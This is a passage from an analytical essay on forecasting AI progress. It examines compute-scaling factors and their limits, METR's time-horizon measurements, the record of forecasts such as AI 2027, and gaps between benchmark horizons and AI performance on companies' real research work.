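| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^30 | 3,000 times |

From GPT-3 to Mythos, training compute doubled about every six months, close to the 3.6-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate may have been too high from the start, since a larger sample of models gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022.

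Lohn and Musser could calculate when the old trend had to end, but not what would replace it. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger training runs. Their research centre, CSET, later reported in its *Summary of Scaling AI* that compute was growing more slowly and that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. The largest training runs have since grown to about 50 times the size of GPT-4's. Showing that 11.5-fold annual growth is unaffordable doesn't rule out 3.6-fold annual growth, which can continue for much longer.

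### Splitting the trend into its factors

A forecaster can test the current trend by splitting it into parts that have different limits:

effective compute = hardware spending × speed per dollar × length of run × algorithmic efficiency

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | About 1.6-fold | Revenue, construction times, electricity |
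| Speed per dollar | About 1.5-fold | Fewer gains from shorter numbers |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | Runs of about a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | A shortage of new data |

The product is about 10-fold a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth in the last section. The figure for speed per dollar is near the middle of Crox's range. The figure for spending is the 2.4-fold yearly growth in the computing power of training hardware divided by the growth in speed per dollar, so any error in the speed-per-dollar figure causes an offsetting error in the spending figure.

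**Length of runs.** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest runs will last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs make little sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better hardware. Suppose a company wants the best model by a fixed date and can't change its hardware during a run. If the available hardware grows at a continuous rate h, a run of L years provides compute proportional to

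L × e^(−hL)

which is greatest when L = 1/h. For 2.4-fold growth a year, h is 0.88 and the best length is about 14 months. If the company also has to fix its algorithms at the start, the best length is only six months. Once runs stop getting longer, physical compute grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes eight years instead of six.

Apollo's money came from one government, whereas AI companies also earn money from customers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is therefore growing much faster than hardware spending needs to grow for AI training to keep its pace. But revenue can't grow 8-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company with $50 billion of revenue would have $3.2 trillion after two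 years, about a tenth of the American economy.

**Chips and construction.** Lohn and Musser also warned that a chip shortage could raise prices. More money does not relieve such a shortage immediately. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost at once, but a $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

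These delays limit how fast compute can grow, even if there is plenty of money. Suppose a company wants to see how well each model performs before it orders ten times as much hardware for the next. If delivery and training take six months each, compute can grow tenfold a year. If delivery takes two and a half years and training still takes six months, compute can grow only about 2.2-fold a year. The company can avoid the delay by ordering before it has seen the results, but it risks billions of dollars on a model that may disappoint.

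Companies are now completing data centres that draw about a gigawatt of electricity. If training hardware grows 2.4-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy each year, power use grows 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt project would become a 25-gigawatt project in six years, using about 5% of the electricity that the United States consumes today. This is physically possible but would take many new power plants and grid connections, so growth could slow well before the country runs short of energy.

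In 2024, the think tank CNAS projected that training runs would reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in the late 2020s or early 2030s, after accounting for cost and hardware limits. If the estimate for Mythos is right and training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, training runs will reach that level in 2028.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

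This is slower than the 3-fold estimate, but the test covered only public methods, and the models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the estimate for Mythos. Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models. They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure. If data has been the main source of gains, progress could stall when companies have used all the good text available. Text written by AI systems might postpone that, though Patel and Han did not test it.

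### What the fall in pretraining loss measures

Some recent evidence points to faster growth instead. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. The model's loss on a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for a probability of 90%. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large amount of text the model has not seen.

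In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

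Steady growth in compute should produce the opposite pattern. In the usual scaling law,

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute, E is the lowest loss possible, and A and α are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss above E, so the improvements shrink as the loss approaches its floor. If the law still holds, a sevenfold acceleration in loss means that effective compute began growing more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

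But the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. On that view, the average over the whole period is a better guide. Loss fell by about 0.07 before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of 0.047 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average, but if gw is right, it partly reflects catching up and a forecaster shouldn't expect it to last.

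Flaws in the measurement could also explain the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration, but with so few models, the date and size of the break are uncertain.

Even an accurate loss curve omits much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model, o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

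### Anthropic's faster progress

METR also studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number and so includes gains from reinforcement learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

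*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The tests mostly have clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may differ. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Readers can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

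*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a one-time jump with Mythos followed by 1.63 times the old growth rate also fits the public data well. A jump brings all forecast dates forward by the same amount, while a higher growth rate brings distant dates forward more.

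Still, the acceleration surprised people who had thought hard about the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### When AI does the research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Based on the figures from the last section, effective compute would have to grow by 10.7², or about 114-fold, a year. If physical compute still grows 3.6-fold, algorithms must supply the other 32-fold, which is a little over three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates two to three times.

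Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling progress with the same experiment compute then takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that a productivity gain of roughly tenfold is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

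Those reports are open to doubt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* found that its engineers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. If the gain was well below eightfold in the spring, AI assistance can't easily explain all of an acceleration that began the previous October. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

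Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI led to a larger one. In Davidson's model, a doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Cotra assumes, however, that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiment compute raises effort by only half a doubling, which gives about 0.6 doublings of efficiency. Each improvement would then be smaller than the last unless companies added chips. But better algorithms may also make each AI researcher more capable. If that doubles the value of their work again, the figure returns to 1.25 and progress accelerates. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to tell which case applies.

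The choice affects a forecast a great deal. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 100,000-fold, which is roughly the increase Crox thought was still needed in late 2024.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stop getting longer and algorithmic progress slows to 1.5-fold | 3.6-fold | 9.0 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 7.2-fold | 5.8 |
| Recent trend continues | 10.7-fold | 4.9 |
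| Pace doubles once | 114-fold | 2.4 |
| Pace doubles now and again every year | Rising | 1.4 |

Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that accelerating progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and want companies to measure it in a standard way. Repeated measurements over the next year or two could distinguish between the explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. If it came from a late gain in reasoning, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new rate. Progress should keep accelerating if AI is speeding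 up its own development, even when training compute grows no faster than before.

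## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

Forecasters can extrapolate the abilities of AI systems directly, without guessing how much computing power human-level AI requires. Many such forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and about a working week by late 2026. The horizon has grown so fast that researchers can already check several forecasts against outcomes.

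### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tests consist mainly of software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a program that classifies data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's human time. For 29% of the 228 tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure.
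2. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times without help, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to human time.
4. The human time at which that chance is 50% is the system's time horizon, which METR plots against the system's release date.

The curve in the third step is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points fix the curve, which implies a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. GPT-5 therefore fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. The horizon also isn't the time that GPT-5 itself spends working, which METR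 ignores.

Unlike a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it can show whether growth is exponential. METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate each system's horizon, so the method doesn't create the exponential trend.

### How forecasts from the trend turned out

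In January 2026 METR revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The next table uses METR's revised figures to forecast the horizon for November 2026. Each forecast starts from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

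| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that month. It put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the middle forecast was almost exact. But a forecaster in January could not have known for sure which period to use, and the three forecasts differ by a factor of five. The new interval gives an even wider range. After a year of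 growth from 40 hours, the figure could be anywhere from about 220 hours (five and a half working weeks) to 2,100 hours (a full working year).

METR predicted in March 2025 that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Extending the seven-month doubling time from a one-hour horizon gives a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. At the newer rate, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2027. The first report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The same article, written after the January revision, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. As of November 2026, METR's data showed no slowdown.

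Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. The first model that METR placed above eight hours came out about six months later.

One new measurement led Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, to raise a forecast sharply. In mid-January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast already looked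 much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few hard tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. Compared with November's figure of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The newest models may bring the figure closer to the March guess before the year ends. The January range, which put 40 hours at its 80th percentile, was more useful than either central figure.

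Cotra also doubts that the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can break a year-long software project into many shorter tasks. If AI systems can do the same, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a project so cleanly may take months and requires someone to understand the whole. A forecaster who requires a horizon of several years for full automation may therefore be overestimating what is needed, but nobody has measured by how much.

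### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI systems automate coding in early 2027, then automate AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of that year. *AI 2027* gave figures for 2025 that the group could check, such as test scores, revenue and computing power.

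*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converted each outcome into a pace. If a quantity rose by 10 points in a period when the scenario had it rising by 20, the pace was 50%. An early example is SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The top score was about 64% when the scenario was published, and the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best system had reached only about 75% by then. That is roughly half the predicted pace.

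Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. They averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but that gives heavy weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75%. They graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, though readers can check numerical predictions much more easily than claims about what is "commonly used".

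At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen 32 months after publication (21 divided by 0.65), in late 2027. Those it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. This calculation assumes a constant pace, whereas progress in the scenario accelerates sharply as AI takes over the research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their own forecasts both later and earlier. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace the best programmers had slipped to late 2029 by January 2026, and Lifland's to early 2032. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timelines, had consistently forecast 2032. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for a similar milestone forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's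 by a similar amount. FutureSearch moved its date only to 2031.

Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He reduced the doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon required for automated coding from three working years to one. In a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the time saved. If the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three working years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. Unlike the doubling time, however, the requirement can't be determined from data, and Kokotajlo lowered it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

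By August, three ways of extrapolating gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved to earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

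These reversals are a better sign than the one-way revisions of the solar and nuclear forecasts. But a forecast date that moves by a year or more within months, mostly in response to the latest measurements, is quite uncertain even if each revision is reasonable. The agreement among three methods in August gave little protection against error because all three lacked the same piece of evidence.

### Trends against human forecasters

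The Forecasting Research Institute has scored early results from its 2022 tournament, whose participants also supplied inputs for the comparison with Cotra's model. Participants forecast how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI systems reached, and experts assigned 21%, 25% and 44%. In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

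Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best general forecasting records underestimated it most. The four results are not independent, since one unexpected advance in mathematical reasoning could affect several of them. METR had not yet published its trend in 2022, so we can't tell from these scores whether extrapolation would have been more accurate than the tournament's forecasts.

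Cotra's January forecast is a more direct comparison, though only one case. The long-run trend gave just under 20 hours. She raised this to 24, which was more accurate, but extrapolating the data since 2023 gave 37 hours and came closer. People who know of a good reason to depart from a trend may still adjust too little. *AI 2027* made the opposite error for 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread read its curve as giving an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. The best model then had a 50% horizon of just over five hours, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter.

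### Has growth started to level off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, and growth slows after that. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its trend to logarithms. On their measure, missing a 150-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts 25 times as much as predicting 8 minutes for a 4-minute horizon, although the second error is proportionally much larger. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems and offered the curve as a plausible alternative to be checked against later data.

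Later data count heavily against it. METR's estimates for the leading models around June 2025 were close to 100 minutes, so a logistic curve that was halfway up at that point would level off at roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and even the bottom of its 95% interval was above five hours. Wagenvoort's fits to simulated S-curves usually erred in the same direction.

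Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two S-curves multiplied together, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. It follows METR's original trend until July 2026, when the horizon would have been about six hours, and then levels off. The reasoning curve was near its halfway point in July, so the horizon could only roughly double, to about 12 hours. A 40-hour horizon is well above that too. But the model allows growth to resume after another breakthrough, so its supporters could say that one has happened. A forecaster who uses such a model should define in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

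Nguyen and Fithian instead question the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. They re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fitting.

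Growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models crossed this range, may therefore look faster than it was. The same effect can't explain recent growth, which has taken place above 30 minutes. METR's revised horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every 3.2 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

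METR's November update also checked the choice of tasks by adding far longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new doubling time was close to the 131 days of the January revision, so the fast trend did not depend on the old tests, which the best models had nearly exhausted. Human times for very long tasks remain a weakness. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

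Another way to keep measuring progress as tests become too easy is to combine many of them, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, a gain that would take about four months at that rate. The index can show when progress speeds up or slows down, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. A forecaster who predicts a score of 200 still has to say what an AI system with that score could do.

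### From test scores to real work

Companies have begun to publish how well AI systems do their staff's actual tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend, using the 80% horizon and estimating METR's figure for each model from its score on the Epoch index. The estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times the horizon Google found. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times the horizons found by both companies.

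Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These larger ratios are probably exaggerated, because a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. Dividing 7 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 35, close to Naam's ratio for matched models.

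The gap also depends on the success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on real research is thus roughly two to three hours, about a fifteenth of METR's working week. Success varies widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. When success rates differ this much among tasks of the same length, agents can have a short 80% horizon even if their 50% horizon is fairly long.

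Naam responds to critics' objections. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate METR's horizons, and the figure of 26.7 hours supports this. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Such a lead could explain why OpenAI trails the most capable model, but not why two measurements of the same model differ.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because a researcher asked for a result that the data can't provide. METR's tests exclude most such tasks. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, an AI system must complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, a factor of about 5.5, and reduce Naam's gap from a factor of 33 to 6. Nobody has published the true share, so this shows only that the objection could matter a great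 deal.

If the real-work and test horizons grow equally fast, even a large gap between them may not delay a forecast by long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam also claims, more damagingly, that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend on METR's tests. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so this is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

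The way companies train AI systems is one reason to expect a lasting difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and tests favour the same kind of task. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents completed projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker when the work needed strategic judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores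 on Epoch's index.

These results can make a milestone hard to score. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. These statements can both be true, because the first allows human direction and does not specify a success rate. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will need a stricter definition before outsiders can grade it.

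Completed tasks must also lead to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The formula in the biotechnology section gives one possible explanation. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise them by only 56%. Further gains would require speeding up the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, where success is harder to verify.
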